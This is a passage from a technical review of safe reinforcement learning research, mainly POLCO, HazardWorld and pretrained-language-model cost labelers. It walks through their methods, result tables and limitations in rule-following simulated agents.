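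The researchers trained the two networks separately, although gradients can pass through the entire model. They reasoned that in joint training the policy would learn from masks and budgets that were still inaccurate, and they report seeing this in their experiments. An interpreter that has only begun to learn may mark the floor and leave the lava unmarked, so an agent trained on its output would learn to avoid the floor. Training the interpreter from scratch by reinforcement learning would also take a lot of data and computation, whereas with correct labels it learned quickly from a smaller dataset.

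Even a fully trained interpreter passes its errors on to the policy, and PCPO's projection step shows how. As Yang and colleagues explain in their paper on PCPO, finding the exact closest policy within the budget is impractical for a large network, so the algorithm uses a linear approximation. With predicted costs and budgets, its condition becomes:

$$a^{\top}(\theta-\theta_k)+b\le 0,\qquad b=\hat J_C(\pi_k)-\hat h_C$$

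The current weights of the policy network are $\theta_k$, the new ones are $\theta$, and $a$ is the gradient of cost, or how cost changes as each weight changes. $b$ is the amount by which the current policy exceeds its budget. If the agent touches water six times per episode on average and may do so four times, $b$ should be 2, and the update has to reduce the cost by two touches. But if the interpreter misses every other touch, the predicted cost is 3, $b$ is −1, and the update may *increase* the cost by one predicted touch. When the predicted cost reaches the budget of four, the agent is touching water eight times per episode.

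PCPO suits this stage partly because a new policy is likely to exceed its budget at first. In that case, the combined problem that its predecessor, CPO, tries to solve may have no solution. PCPO's projection step can still move the policy back toward the budget. Its guarantee is weaker, though, because the bound on violations after an update grows with the amount by which the policy already exceeds the budget.

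PCPO also needs a measure of distance between policies, which can compare either the two networks' weights or the probabilities they give to each action. POLCO compares the probabilities, using Kullback–Leibler divergence, because this performed better.

POLCO discounts reward by a factor of 0.99 per step but does not discount cost, so the total cost is a plain count that can be compared with a number in the rule. If cost were discounted at the same rate, a touch near the end of a 200-step episode would count as less than 0.15 of a touch, and an agent could touch the water more than four times without the total exceeding a limit of four, if it did so late in the episode. However, the theoretical bound on PCPO's violations has $(1-\gamma)^2$ in its denominator, so it gives no finite limit when the discount factor for cost is 1.

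### A smaller interpreter for the robot

HazardWorld's robot observes a list of 109 numbers, so there is no grid to mark. For this version, Yang and colleagues had the interpreter describe danger only by the type of object that the text forbids. From "Three feet is the minimum distance to all the dark blue circles", it should predict "hazards", the benchmark's name for its dark blue puddles. The program turns this prediction into a list of zeros with a single 1 in the position for that type, such as (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), and attaches it to the observation, together with the predicted budget and the current value of the cost budget.

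This shifts much of the grounding to the policy network. In the grid, the mask marks the forbidden cells. In the robot task, the interpreter gives the policy network only the type of object to avoid, so the network must learn by trial and error which of the 109 numbers indicate how close such an object is. The robot's inputs include no separate entry for a safe distance, so it is less clear how a policy could follow "three feet" differently from "one foot". The list has one position for each of the five types, so it cannot represent a sixth hazard.

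The researchers also used CPO instead of PCPO to adapt the robot's policy to its new tasks. The interpreter can be used with any algorithm that takes a cost and a budget.

### Adding masks to combine rules

Yang and colleagues impose several rules at once by adding the constraint masks together. If one mask marks the water cells and another marks the lava cells, their sum marks both.

Training a policy for every combination of rules would quickly become impractical, since the grid's 18 budgetary rules alone allow 108 pairs about different terrains. The PCPO paper describes handling several constraints by projecting the policy onto each in turn during training. This requires the constraints to be available at that stage, whereas adding masks can accommodate a rule introduced later.

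Adding the masks makes sense when the rules forbid different cells. If two rules forbid the same cell, it gets a value of 2, which never appeared in the policy network's training because that used one rule at a time. Budgets are also harder to combine than masks. Suppose the agent may touch water four times and lava once, and has touched each twice. The cost budget mask can represent this with −2 in the water cells and 1 in the lava cells, and Yang and colleagues note that its entries could differ in this way. But the program attaches only a single budget number after the convolution, and neither four nor one is correct for both rules.

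### A proposal for camera images

The researchers did not test POLCO on camera images, but the paper's supplement outlines how future work might do so. An object segmentation method would draw a bounding box around each object in the image. The interpreter's mask would be the same size as the image, with ones inside the boxes of objects the rule forbids and zeros inside the other boxes. The cost budget mask would follow the same pattern. For a robot with its own camera, the researchers propose shifting the observation and both masks to a first-person view.

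The proposal would preserve the basic design, since the policy network would still receive a map of what to avoid. Most of the difficulty would move to the segmentation method, which would have to find the television before the interpreter could mark it. A bounding box is also less precise than a grid cell. The rectangle around a floor lamp includes empty space on either side of the pole, and a distant lamp can appear next to a chair that the robot is about to touch. The interpreter can mark a safe distance directly in the grid, where two cells always equal two steps, but the same number of pixels in an image can represent a few centimeters or several meters. A rule such as "don't get too close to the TV" would therefore require a depth estimate, which the proposal does not include.

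## 2021: what the HazardWorld experiments showed about generalization

Yang and colleagues compared POLCO with three simpler agents. One chose moves at random. The other two used a network called constraint-fusion, which has no constraint mask or budget prediction. An LSTM turns the rule into a list of numbers, a CNN does the same for the observation, and further layers turn the combined list into a probability for each move.

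The researchers trained one copy of the fused network with PCPO, so it had to learn what the sentences meant while learning the task. They trained the other with trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which is PCPO's reward step without the projection. TRPO optimizes only reward, so this copy shows how often an agent breaks the rules when it isn't trained to follow them. The fused network had almost the same number of parameters as POLCO, so a difference in size cannot explain the results.

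The two measures were average reward and average excess cost, the amount by which violations exceed the budget. The 2021 paper shows its results only as bar charts, but the 2020 version gives numbers for the test that pairs unseen texts with the training rewards. The 2020 version also reports negative excess, so a score of −1.1 means the agent left 1.1 of its budget unused. It includes two agents that the 2021 version omits, both with POLCO's policy network, one trained with TRPO and the other with a fixed penalty of 1 per violation.

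### New wordings

Each entry in the table gives the average reward, out of a possible 6 points, followed by the excess cost.

| Agent | Budgetary, budget 0 | Budgetary, budget 4 | Relational | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 1.2 / 17.8 | 1.2 / 13.8 | 0.9 / 19.1 | 1.1 / 9.8 |
| Fused network, TRPO | 3.6 / 12.1 | 3.6 / 8.7 | 2.2 / 11.2 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Fused network, PCPO | 0.5 / 4.0 | 0.5 / 0.2 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 3.4 / 11.3 |
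| POLCO's network, TRPO | 5.7 / 8.0 | 5.7 / 2.4 | 5.1 / 17.3 | 5.8 / 2.5 |
| POLCO's network, fixed penalty | 0.3 / 0.1 | 0.3 / −3.8 | 0.4 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 4.5 |
| POLCO | 5.0 / 1.9 | 5.1 / −1.1 | 1.1 / 0.0 | 5.1 / 1.0 |

With a budget of zero, meaning the agent must never touch the water, POLCO earned most of the available reward and had less than half the violations of the fused agent trained with PCPO, which earned almost no reward. However, POLCO still touched the water about twice per episode.

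Adding the budget back to the excess gives the total number of violations. When the budget rose from zero to four, POLCO's total rose from 1.9 to 2.9, and the fused PCPO agent's rose from 4.0 to 4.2. The fused agent therefore behaved almost the same whatever number the sentence contained, and its excess fell mainly because the limit was higher. POLCO adjusted its behavior somewhat, but it could gain little by using the rest of its allowance because it was already earning 5 points out of 6.

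For relational rules, POLCO stayed within the limit but earned only 1.1 points, slightly more than the random walk. The same network trained for reward alone earned 5.1, so an agent that ignored the rule could reach the objects. Some of them may have been impossible to reach without breaking the rule, because a rule against coming within three steps of water forbids a large part of a small map. The paper does not report the best reward possible under each rule, so it is unclear how much reward POLCO lost through excessive caution.

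The sequential results for the two fused agents appear to be swapped. An agent that ignores cost is unlikely to finish with no reward and no violations, and the PCPO agent has far more violations here than in any other column. A swap would not affect POLCO's result of 5.1 points with an excess of 1.0.

In the 2020 version, Yang and colleagues also tested the interpreter by itself on unseen texts, comparing it with a simple baseline that uses word statistics to estimate which terrain a sentence forbids.

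| Kind of rule | Cells correct, interpreter | Cells correct, word statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Budgetary | 96.1% | 95.9% |
| Sequential | 91.8% | 91.4% |
| Relational | 81.5% | 65.5% |

On budgetary and sequential rules, the word-statistics baseline did nearly as well as the trained interpreter. This supports the suspicion that an agent can handle many of HazardWorld's unfamiliar sentences by spotting familiar words. The interpreter was much better on relational rules, where knowing the terrain is not enough, but it still got an average of about nine of the 49 cells in each view wrong. It also predicted budgets more accurately on budgetary rules, with a mean squared error of 0.21 against the baseline's 0.74.

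The percentages in the table make both methods look better than they are, because a view may contain few forbidden cells. If only two of the 49 cells are forbidden, a blank mask is 96% correct. A more informative measure is the probability that the interpreter rates a random forbidden cell as more dangerous than a random allowed one. This was 98% for budgetary rules, 97% for sequential rules and 91% for relational rules, so the interpreter learned to locate hazards. The paper doesn't report this measure for the baseline.

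### New tasks

In the main evaluation, the agents had to adapt to new rewards without a cost signal from the simulator. Yang and colleagues found that POLCO earned more reward with less excess cost than the baselines for all three kinds of rule in the grid. The fused PCPO agent exceeded its budget by more than POLCO did, and in most cases it did not improve its reward. The researchers concluded that it could not transfer what it had learned about the rules.

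The robot results were more mixed. POLCO earned more reward with fewer violations in most cases. Under budgetary rules with a budget of zero, the fused agent that ignored violations earned the most reward but had very large violations. The random agent had relatively few violations because random forces on its two controls barely moved it, so a low violation count does not show that an agent has understood a rule.

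POLCO's interpreter can still supply costs during this phase, but the fused network has no part that predicts them. The network avoids lava only through behavior it learned earlier, which training on a new reward can overwrite. This illustrates the benefit of a separate interpreter, but it also means the test compares an agent that has a cost signal with one that does not.

The new tasks were also fairly similar to the old ones. The only changes were a negative reward for the key in the grid and additional goals for the robot. Neither change is like a household robot switching from vacuuming to watering plants, which would require new actions.

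### Several rules at once

One test combined rules by adding their masks. POLCO received no further training for this test but still earned more reward and had fewer violations than the baselines. The fused PCPO agent did worse on both measures.

This is stronger evidence for reuse than the test with new rewards, because POLCO could not train on the combinations. The comparison with the fused network is less informative, since that network has no masks to add together and the paper does not describe how it received more than one sentence.

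The researchers ran this test only in the grid and reported results separately for budgetary, relational and sequential rules. They gave no result for a mixture of these types, such as a limit on steps in lava together with a ban on entering water after grass. They also did not combine several rules with a new task, although a household robot would regularly face both.

### What "up to 11 times" covers

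The abstract of the 2021 paper claims higher rewards, "up to 11x", and fewer violations, "by 1.8x", than existing approaches. The introduction gives the second figure as "up to 1.8x". Both figures are best treated as the most favorable results among many comparisons across agents, budgets, kinds of rule and the two versions of HazardWorld. The paper does not identify which comparisons produced them.

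A reward ratio can become very large when the baseline earns almost nothing. In the 2020 results for a budget of four, POLCO earned about 10 times as much as the fused PCPO agent (5.1 points against 0.5), but only 1.4 times as much as the fused agent that ignored cost (3.6 points). POLCO's score of 5.1 out of 6 is a better measure of how well it does the task than either ratio.

If "1.8 times fewer" means that a baseline's excess cost was 1.8 times POLCO's, then POLCO's was about 44% lower. The 2020 version claimed 76% fewer violations and 6 to 7 times the reward, averaged over the three kinds of rule. The two sets of figures are not comparable, because the 2020 figures are averages, the 2021 figures are best cases, and the 2021 paper's main test was the change of rewards.

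### The ablation with true masks

In an ablation under budgetary rules, Yang and colleagues removed parts of POLCO's policy input to find out what each contributes. They used the true masks and budgets instead of the interpreter's predictions. The 2020 version of the paper reports the results, again as reward followed by excess cost.

| Version of POLCO | Budget 0 | Budget 2 | Budget 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
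| Full | 5.4 / 1.5 | 5.5 / 0.2 | 5.5 / −0.9 |
| Without the constraint mask | 3.9 / 2.5 | 4.1 / 0.8 | 4.0 / −1.8 |
| Without the cost budget mask | 5.2 / 2.3 | 5.2 / 0.2 | 5.2 / −1.6 |
| Without the separate budget number | 4.5 / 1.6 | 4.6 / 0.2 | 4.6 / −1.2 |

The paper reports that removing the constraint mask increases the agent's excess cost by 66.67%. This figure matches the results for a budget of zero, where the excess rises from 1.5 to 2.5 violations per episode. At a budget of two, it rises from 0.2 to 0.8, and at four, both versions stay within the limit.

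The formula for the cost budget mask suggests why the constraint mask matters most at a budget of zero. The cost budget mask can also show the agent where the hazards are, because only forbidden cells can have nonzero values. With a budget of two, those cells start at −2, so the agent can locate them from the beginning. But when the budget is zero, they start at $0-0=0$ like every other cell, so an agent without the constraint mask cannot tell which terrain is forbidden until it has stepped on it.

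The cost budget mask seems to help the agent adapt to its budget. In the full version, total violations rise from 1.5 to 2.2 to 3.1 as the budget increases. Without the mask, they stay between 2.2 and 2.4.

The researchers supplied the correct masks, so none of these figures reflects interpreter errors. The ablation measures only how well the policy network uses correct information about a rule, and only for budgetary rules.

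Comparing this result with the earlier test gives a rough estimate of how many violations the interpreter's errors caused. At a budget of zero, POLCO had an excess of 1.9 with predicted masks and 1.5 with true ones, so perfect masks would have prevented only about a fifth of the violations. This suggests that the policy was the larger problem. The share could be quite different for relational rules, where the interpreter made many more mistakes.

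### Does modularity enable reuse?

Yang and colleagues summarize the thesis behind POLCO as "modularity enables reuse". The grid results support this, because POLCO could reuse its interpreter with new rewards and with several rules at once, while the fused network did badly in both cases.

The 2020 version contains another test of reuse, which the 2021 paper leaves out. The researchers trained agents in HazardWorld and then tested them under budgetary rules in Lavawall, a grid with the same rewards and moves but with lava as its only hazard. What the interpreter had learned about lava was useful on the new maps. POLCO earned between 3.7 and 4.5 points, against 0.7 for the fused PCPO agent, and exceeded its budgets by less. However, it still exceeded every budget tested, by 2.9 violations at a budget of zero and 1.8 at a budget of four. POLCO's network with a fixed penalty earned only 1.8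 points but never went over budget.

These experiments also do not isolate modularity as the cause of the better results. POLCO's interpreter learned from correct masks, while the fused network had no such labels, so the improvement could come from the additional supervision instead of the separation into two parts. Training a fused network to predict the same masks as a side task would help distinguish these explanations, but the researchers did not report such a baseline.

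POLCO's policy network also had an advantage unrelated to obeying rules. When the researchers trained it and the fused network with TRPO, which gives an agent no reason to avoid violations, POLCO's network earned 5.7 points under budgetary rules and the fused network earned 3.6. Yang and colleagues concluded in 2020 that POLCO's network is easier to train, which may explain part of the gap in reward between POLCO and the fused PCPO agent. The 2021 version of the paper omits the TRPO comparison.

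The baselines also limit the conclusion. Apart from the random walk, the 2021 experiments compare POLCO with only one other design. They leave out the constraint checker of Prakash and colleagues. Like POLCO's constraint component, the checker is trained separately from the policy and could, in principle, keep supplying costs on a new task. Including it would have been a good test of whether POLCO's detailed masks are better than a simple prediction that the agent has broken a rule.

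The results also have no error bars, which would show how much the scores vary between training runs. In the paper's checklist, the researchers marked the error-bar question as not applicable and wrote that they followed the usual style of machine learning papers. Chance is unlikely to explain a difference as large as 5.0 points against 0.5, but it could easily explain smaller ones, such as the average of 2.22% fewer violations for the full version in the ablation.

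Independent evidence is limited. *SRL NLC Report* describes a student's attempt to reproduce the paper with a Transformer in place of the interpreter's LSTM. The new interpreter reached about 91% accuracy, but the student generated the rules from a fixed set of phrases. The result suggests that a Transformer can learn similar masks. The student reported no results for a trained policy, so the attempt does not show whether an agent can reuse the masks.

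The 2021 results therefore support a narrower version of the thesis: an interpreter trained on labeled examples of certain rules can remain useful for those rules when the task changes, and its masks can be combined without retraining the policy. The experiments did not test whether modularity also helps with unfamiliar rules, because HazardWorld draws its training and evaluation rules from the same set.

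### What the experiments did not test

Every hazard in the tests had also appeared in training. Lavawall removed water and grass but added nothing, and the robot encountered the same five types of object throughout.

Yang and colleagues also did not test an unfamiliar kind of rule. "Do not spend more than three steps in a row on grass" uses familiar words, but its cost depends on consecutive steps, which none of HazardWorld's definitions cover. The interpreter for budgetary rules might identify the right terrain and the number three, then count every step on grass during the episode. They describe HazardWorld as a benchmark that should gain new types of constraints and new environments over time.

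The experiments also lacked realistic images. The researchers did not measure how POLCO performs on a new task before fine-tuning, so the experiments do not show whether it could switch tasks without further training. *From Text to Trajectory* examined transfer again in 2024.

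## 2024: pretrained language models as cost labelers

POLCO's interpreter learned what "water" refers to from correct masks that the simulator supplied. A model pretrained on large amounts of text has already learned how "water" relates to words such as "swim" and "river". *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models* (Lou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses this knowledge in place of such labels. Its method compares a rule with a written description of the agent's situation and counts a violation if the two texts are similar enough in meaning.

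### From a rule to a cost in four steps

Wang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, wrote a rule which tells the agent that it has magic shoes for walking on lava and meadow but cannot swim. The method of Lou and colleagues would process such a rule as follows:

1. GPT-3.5, a language model that generates text, shortens the rule and removes anything vague or redundant. The result might be "Do not enter water."
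2. A hand-written program, the descriptor, turns the agent's observation and action into a sentence by filling in a template, such as "Agent is on a water tile."
3. A small pretrained sentence encoder from the BERT family computes one embedding for the shortened rule and another for the description.
4. The program computes the cosine similarity of the two embeddings and predicts a violation if it exceeds a threshold.

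The predicted cost is therefore:

$$\hat c=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \cos(h_c,h_o)>T\\[2pt] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $h_c$ is the embedding of the shortened rule, $h_o$ is the embedding of the description, and $T$ is the threshold. The paper sets $T$ to 0.4 in the grid world and 0.55 in the robot task. Suppose "Do not enter water" scores 0.7 against "Agent is on a water tile" and 0.5 against "Agent is next to a water tile". A threshold of 0.4 counts both situations as violations, while 0.55 counts only the first. The paper's main text does not explain why it uses these two thresholds. Choosing a good threshold would normally require some examples of violations, which is the kind of label the method is meant to avoid.

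Similarity is only an indirect sign of a violation, because it measures whether two texts are about the same thing. "Agent has just left the water" shares a topic with a prohibition on entering water but doesn't describe a violation. The method works only if the templates produce sentences that resemble a prohibition when, and only when, the agent is breaking it.

The predicted costs then replace true costs in an ordinary Lagrangian method built on proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how much the policy can change in one update. The policy network receives the agent's usual observation and the rule's embedding. Unlike POLCO's policy, it gets no map of forbidden cells, so it has to learn by trial and error which parts of the observation the rule concerns.

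### Fine-tuning on pairs of rules

Before training the agent, Lou and colleagues fine-tuned the sentence encoder so that rules with the same meaning would have similar embeddings. They used a contrastive loss, which compares two rules at a time:

$$\mathcal L=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac12\Bigl(Y^i-\cos\bigl(h^i_{c_1},h^i_{c_2}\bigr)\Bigr)^2$$

The target $Y^i$ is 1 if both rules in pair $i$ forbid the same thing and 0 otherwise. For two rules with a similarity of 0.6, the loss is $\frac12(1-0.6)^2=0.08$ if both forbid lava, and training moves their embeddings closer together. If one forbids lava and the other water, the loss is $\frac12(0-0.6)^2=0.18$, and training moves the embeddings apart. The researchers ran ten iterations with 128 random pairs in each.

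The encoder is fine-tuned only on pairs of rules, but the costs depend on comparing a rule with a description. Fine-tuning still improved that comparison, likely because moving "avoid lava" away from "avoid water" also changes how the encoder represents the words "lava" and "water" in a description.

Someone who knows what each rule forbids has to supply the targets. This takes far less work than labeling every cell in a million observations. For 20 rules, a person could write the forbidden hazard next to each sentence and derive the targets for all 190 possible pairs from that list.

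### Twenty rules per environment

The experiments used HazardWorld's grid and SafetyGoal, a robot task from the newer Safety-Gymnasium collection. One grid layout, "random", scattered lava, water and grass over the map, and the other, "longpath", filled the map with lava except for one winding path. In SafetyGoal, the robot had to reach a series of goals among 8, 16 or 24 hazards. The hazards were split equally into four types: poisonous, burning, radioactive and biological. Each environment came with 20 rules, and the agent received one at the start of each episode.

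Lou and colleagues ran every method with four random seeds. They compared their method with plain PPO, which ignores cost, and with a Lagrangian version of PPO that received the true cost at every step. In the robot task, they also compared it with CPO, again using true costs. The agents that received true costs also received the embedding of the rule, so the Lagrangian comparison isolates the effect of replacing true costs with predicted ones.

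In the paper's graphs of the main results, the agent trained on predicted costs learned to avoid violations about as well as the agents trained on true costs, and in some tasks it committed fewer. The researchers suggest that the labeler marked risky but permitted actions, such as walking along the edge of a cliff, as violations, which made the policy more cautious.

On the random grid, both Lagrangian agents earned more reward than plain PPO. Lou and colleagues attribute this to a reward that shrinks to a tenth of its original value over an episode and an incentive to finish before breaking more rules. But plain PPO also earns more by finishing early, so this doesn't explain why it failed to learn to do so.

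The comparison uses the grid built for POLCO but leaves out POLCO itself and the constraint checker of Prakash and colleagues, so it cannot show whether pretrained models produce better costs than these earlier labelers. The rules were also simpler in content than HazardWorld's, since each one required the agent to avoid one kind of hazard. "Free-form" refers to the wording of the rules, which Lou and colleagues describe as less direct than in earlier work.

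Twenty sentences are also a small sample of free-form language compared with HazardWorld's 984 for the grid alone. Lou and colleagues list their rules in a supplement and don't mention in the main text reserving any for evaluation. If the fine-tuning pairs came from the same 20 rules, the 1,280 samples would have covered each of the 190 possible pairs almost seven times on average. These experiments are weak evidence that the pretrained encoder handles new wordings better than an LSTM trained on HazardWorld, though it may well do so. Lou and colleagues also kept the rewards unchanged, so they did not repeat the test of new tasks that was central to the 2021 work.

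### Missed violations and false alarms

Lou and colleagues measured label accuracy on the random grid layout. Precision is the share of predicted violations that are real, recall is the share of real violations that the labeler detects, and the F1 score combines the two. Precision and recall can be used to calculate the number of errors per 100 real violations.

| | With fine-tuning | Without fine-tuning |
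|---|---|---|
| Precision | 89.8% | 87.4% |
| Recall | 98.0% | 86.6% |
| F1 score | 93.7% | 87.0% |
| Missed per 100 real violations | 2 | About 13 |
| False alarms per 100 real violations | About 11 | About 12 |

Fine-tuning removed most of the missed violations and few of the false alarms. For a safety rule, that is the more useful improvement.

The errors are unlikely to be spread evenly, though. Once GPT-3.5 has shortened a rule, a given description always has the same similarity to it, so the labeler either always detects that situation or never does. Missing 13 of every 100 violations could mean that it misses every violation of two or three of the 20 rules. An agent trained on those costs would have no reason to obey those rules. Results for each rule would be more informative than an average.

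The total can also be nearly correct when individual labels are wrong. Without fine-tuning, the labeler predicts about 99 violations for every 100 real ones because its misses and false alarms nearly cancel out, while with fine-tuning it predicts about 109. The Lagrange multiplier depends on the total, so at the same budget the fine-tuned labeler allows slightly fewer real violations, which fits the conservative behavior that Lou and colleagues observed.

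The labeler's precision depends on how often the agent breaks the rules, which training is supposed to reduce, so a precision of 89.8% at one stage of training may not hold later. If the agent commits 100 violations in 1,000 steps, 11 false alarms in the other 900 steps are a rate of about 1.2%. If the agent improves to 10 violations per 1,000 steps and the labeler's error rates stay the same, the labeler will detect about 10 real violations and raise about 12 false alarms. More than half of the cost would then come from permitted behavior.

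### Shortening the rule

Lou and colleagues tested GPT-3.5's contribution by removing the shortening step and encoding the original sentences directly. On the longpath layout, violations rose from 3.2 to 6.8 per episode, while reward stayed about the same. The predicted costs also became much less accurate.

The rule about magic shoes suggests why, since it mentions the allowed terrains, lava and meadow, but never uses the word "water". An encoder that processes the whole rule may give it an embedding close to "Agent is on a lava tile" and far from "Agent is on a water tile", so the labeler would penalize the wrong terrain. The shortened rule omits the allowed terrains and uses the word "water" for the forbidden one. GPT-3.5 thus does much of the interpretation, which leaves the encoder with the easier task of matching two short sentences.

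The average of 3.2 violations is hard to interpret because lava is the only hazard on the longpath layout, so the agent cannot break a rule about water or grass. If a third of the episodes had a rule against lava and the average covers all episodes, the agent stepped on forbidden lava nearly ten times, on average, in the episodes with that rule.

### Asking GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 directly

A simpler way to label costs is to give a language model the rule and the description and ask whether the agent has broken the rule. Lou and colleagues tried this on the longpath layout with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and trained policies on the answers. GPT-3.5 did worst on every measure, with the lowest reward, the most violations and poor cost predictions. GPT-4 missed far fewer violations, and its policy gradually learned to earn high rewards, but that policy still did worse than the one trained on similarity scores.

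This result covers only two models, both from 2023 or earlier, and one set of prompts. Better models or prompts could reverse the ranking, since the question is not inherently difficult when the description already names the terrain. The large improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 also suggests this. The practical advantage of embeddings is that a small encoder needs much less compute to process a description at every training step than a large model needs to generate an answer.

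### An LSTM that could guide the policy but not label violations

The most informative ablation replaced the pretrained encoder with an LSTM, the kind of network POLCO uses to process the rule. The researchers first trained the LSTM with the same contrastive loss for ten iterations, then ran it in two conditions on the random grid layout.

| Encoder | Source of costs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | True costs | Strong performance |
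| LSTM | Similarity of LSTM embeddings | Training collapsed |
| Pretrained encoder | Similarity of its embeddings | The policy learned to avoid violations |

To guide the policy, an encoder only has to give different embeddings to rules that forbid different things. Any consistent set of embeddings will work, because the agent learns what each one means from the true costs. For example, if the embedding for "avoid lava" is (1, 0), an agent given that embedding incurs a cost when it steps on lava, and learns to associate (1, 0) with avoiding lava.

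A labeler has no such feedback and must place "avoid lava" close to "Agent is on a lava tile" and far from "Agent is on a grass tile" before the agent has learned anything. The LSTM was trained only on pairs of rules, so its training never connected rules with descriptions. The pretrained encoder had already learned which sentences are about the same subject.

Lou and colleagues argue that earlier methods could handle only structured or fixed forms of language because they relied on recurrent networks such as LSTMs. In their own ablation, however, an LSTM represented the 20 rules well enough for the policy. POLCO's LSTM could also produce usable costs, because its designers trained it on correct masks. Pretraining helped most where nobody had supplied such labels.

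### What "no ground-truth cost" means

Lou and colleagues state that their method needs no ground-truth cost at any stage of training or evaluation. The agent never receives this cost, but the researchers used it to count violations and to calculate precision and recall. Even for training, the claim depends on what counts as ground truth, because the descriptor gets its information about hazards from the simulator.

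Wang and colleagues, whose team included two of the researchers behind the 2024 method, list the templates for their own grid in an appendix. If an agent stands on lava, the descriptor writes that it is on a lava tile and adds "Hazard detected!" A program has already found the agent's cell, identified its contents and classified them as dangerous, so the language model only has to decide whether the rule is about the same terrain. Of the three tasks described earlier, the pretrained models do the reading and hand-written code does most of the grounding.

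Templates still save labor. Engineers must write a separate cost function for each rule, but they need only one set of templates for each environment. A user can then switch from forbidding lava to forbidding water without any new code. The saving disappears if a rule concerns something the templates do not mention. Lou and colleagues object to hand-written cost functions partly because the designer must know every harmful object in advance, or an unexpected one may damage the agent. Templates have the same weakness. If none of them mentions broken glass, the description will not change when the robot drives over it, and the rule "stay away from broken glass" will never lead to a cost.

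Lou and colleagues mention that a captioning model, which describes images in words, could replace the templates. This would remove the hand-written code but add a new source of error, since a caption might leave out the glass or mention it only when it is in the middle of the picture.

In text-based games, the environment itself produces the description. *SCERL*, a 2022 safety benchmark by Hoang, Ratnakar and colleagues, contains 20 such games with rules that represent physical safety problems, a monitor that records violations, and a generator for further games. According to IBM's *SCERL* code page, the problems include harmful side effects, safe exploration, and oversight of behavior that is hard for people to check. Researchers could use such games to test how well a labeler reads rules separately from how well it perceives the world. The games would not solve the grounding problem for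 a robot, whose cameras produce images rather than text.

### Several agents and a yes-or-no question

Wang and colleagues extended the approach to teams of agents that share a reward but each incur their own costs. They found that similarity alone could give an insufficient understanding of the rules, so their method, SMALL, also asks a language model whether agent $i$ has broken the rule. The cost combines both signals:

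$$\hat c_t^{\,i}=v_t^i\cdot \mathrm{sim}\bigl(E_l,E_{o,t}^i\bigr)$$

The flag $v_t^i$ is 1 if the model answers yes and 0 if it answers no, $E_l$ is the embedding of the rule, and $E_{o,t}^i$ is the embedding of the description of agent $i$ at step $t$. If the two embeddings have a similarity of 0.6, the cost is 0.6 for a yes and 0 for a no. The total cost is therefore no longer the number of violations. Ten violations with a similarity of 0.6 add up to 6, so a budget of 6 would permit all ten.

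Wang and colleagues tested the parts of the method on two simulated four-legged robots, which had to reach goals without touching blue circles. The table gives averages over three runs. The first row, added in the version published in 2026, shows a multi-agent form of PPO that receives the rule but no cost.

| Version | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| No predicted costs | 12.5 | 22.4 |
| Full method | 11.6 | 5.8 |
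| Without the yes-or-no answer | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| Without the descriptor | 7.9 | 9.6 |
| Without fine-tuning | 6.3 | 10.5 |

Without the yes-or-no answer, the robots lost more than half of their reward, while their cost changed little relative to the variation between runs. One would expect this from a labeler that raises many false alarms. Giving the encoder the raw text of the observation instead of the descriptor's summary increased the cost by about two thirds, which is further evidence of how much the hand-written descriptor contributes. The 2026 version calls the descriptor "hand-engineered and therefore brittle" when observations change. None of the ablations uses the yes-or-no answer alone, so they do not show whether similarity adds anything once a model has judged the violation.

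The 2024 version used Llama3-8B for the question, while the 2026 version names Qwen3-0.6B, which has less than a tenth as many parameters. The ablation figures in the two versions are the same apart from rounding, so they provide no evidence about whether the smaller model is sufficient.

The rules are less varied than the description of the benchmark suggests. The grid contains lava, water and grass, but all 83 rules in the 2024 appendix forbid water and collisions and allow lava and grass. A program that ignored the text and always penalized water and collisions would therefore make no mistakes. One layout, with a single safe path through lava, is supposed to be difficult when the rule forbids lava, but none of the listed rules does. The four grid templates in the appendix also never mention another robot, so a language model that receives only those descriptions cannot detect the collisions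 that every rule prohibits.

Wang and colleagues addressed one gap in the earlier work by fine-tuning the encoder on a separate set of rules, and they conclude that the method can understand descriptions it has never encountered. But all three example sentences they give from the fine-tuning set also appear in the robot rules used to train the policy, so the separation was evidently incomplete. Even a complete separation would mostly have tested rewordings of familiar rules such as "avoid blue circles".

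The 2026 version adds a more realistic test, a simulated highway with five learning cars, five other cars and four rules from the UK Highway Code. Violations fell markedly under all four rules, though not to zero, and reward was 10–15% lower in some cases. Wang and colleagues do not claim a formal safety guarantee.

### Budgets, distances and order

A similarity score doesn't capture everything in HazardWorld's three kinds of rule. A budgetary rule such as "You can get in lava, but only once" includes a number, which POLCO predicts from the text. Lou and colleagues instead set the budget in the training setup, so the sentence has no influence on it. Their contrastive loss could also remove the number from the embedding. "At most one step on lava" and "at most five steps on lava" concern the same terrain, so if the person labeling the pairs gives them a target of 1, training will make their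 embeddings more alike. The policy receives the rule only through that embedding, so it would have trouble telling the two budgets apart. A designer could avoid this by having GPT-3.5 extract the number separately, but Lou and colleagues did not test this.

For a relational rule, the descriptor has to report distances. Wang and colleagues' grid templates distinguish only between being on a hazard and being next to one, so a hazard two cells away gets the same description as one five cells away. Adding the distance to the text would not be enough, because the labeler would still have to decide which of two numbers is larger, and cosine similarity has no operation for that. The rule "Stay three steps from water" is worded similarly to both "Water is two steps away", which violates it, and "Water is four steps away", which does not.

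Constraints that depend on the order of events are the most difficult case. Under "Make sure you don't walk on water after walking on grass", the description "Agent is on a water tile" should lead to a cost only if the agent has already visited grass. The descriptor receives only the current observation and action, so the similarity is the same before and after that visit. An engineer could add earlier events to the description, but the encoder would then have to distinguish "on water, earlier on grass" from "on grass, earlier on water", which contain the same words and probably have similar embeddings. A language model that answers yes or no is better suited to this comparison, but it also needs the history, and Wang and colleagues' prompt includes only the current observation. *From Text to Trajectory*, also from 2024, addresses rules that depend on a whole trajectory.

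## 2024: rules that concern a whole trajectory

Suppose two agents stand on the same lava cell under the rule "do not touch lava more than three times". The first is touching lava for the first time and the second for the fourth. Their observations are identical, but only the second agent has broken the rule. A labeler that receives one frame at a time, such as Lou and colleagues' similarity threshold, has to give both the same cost.

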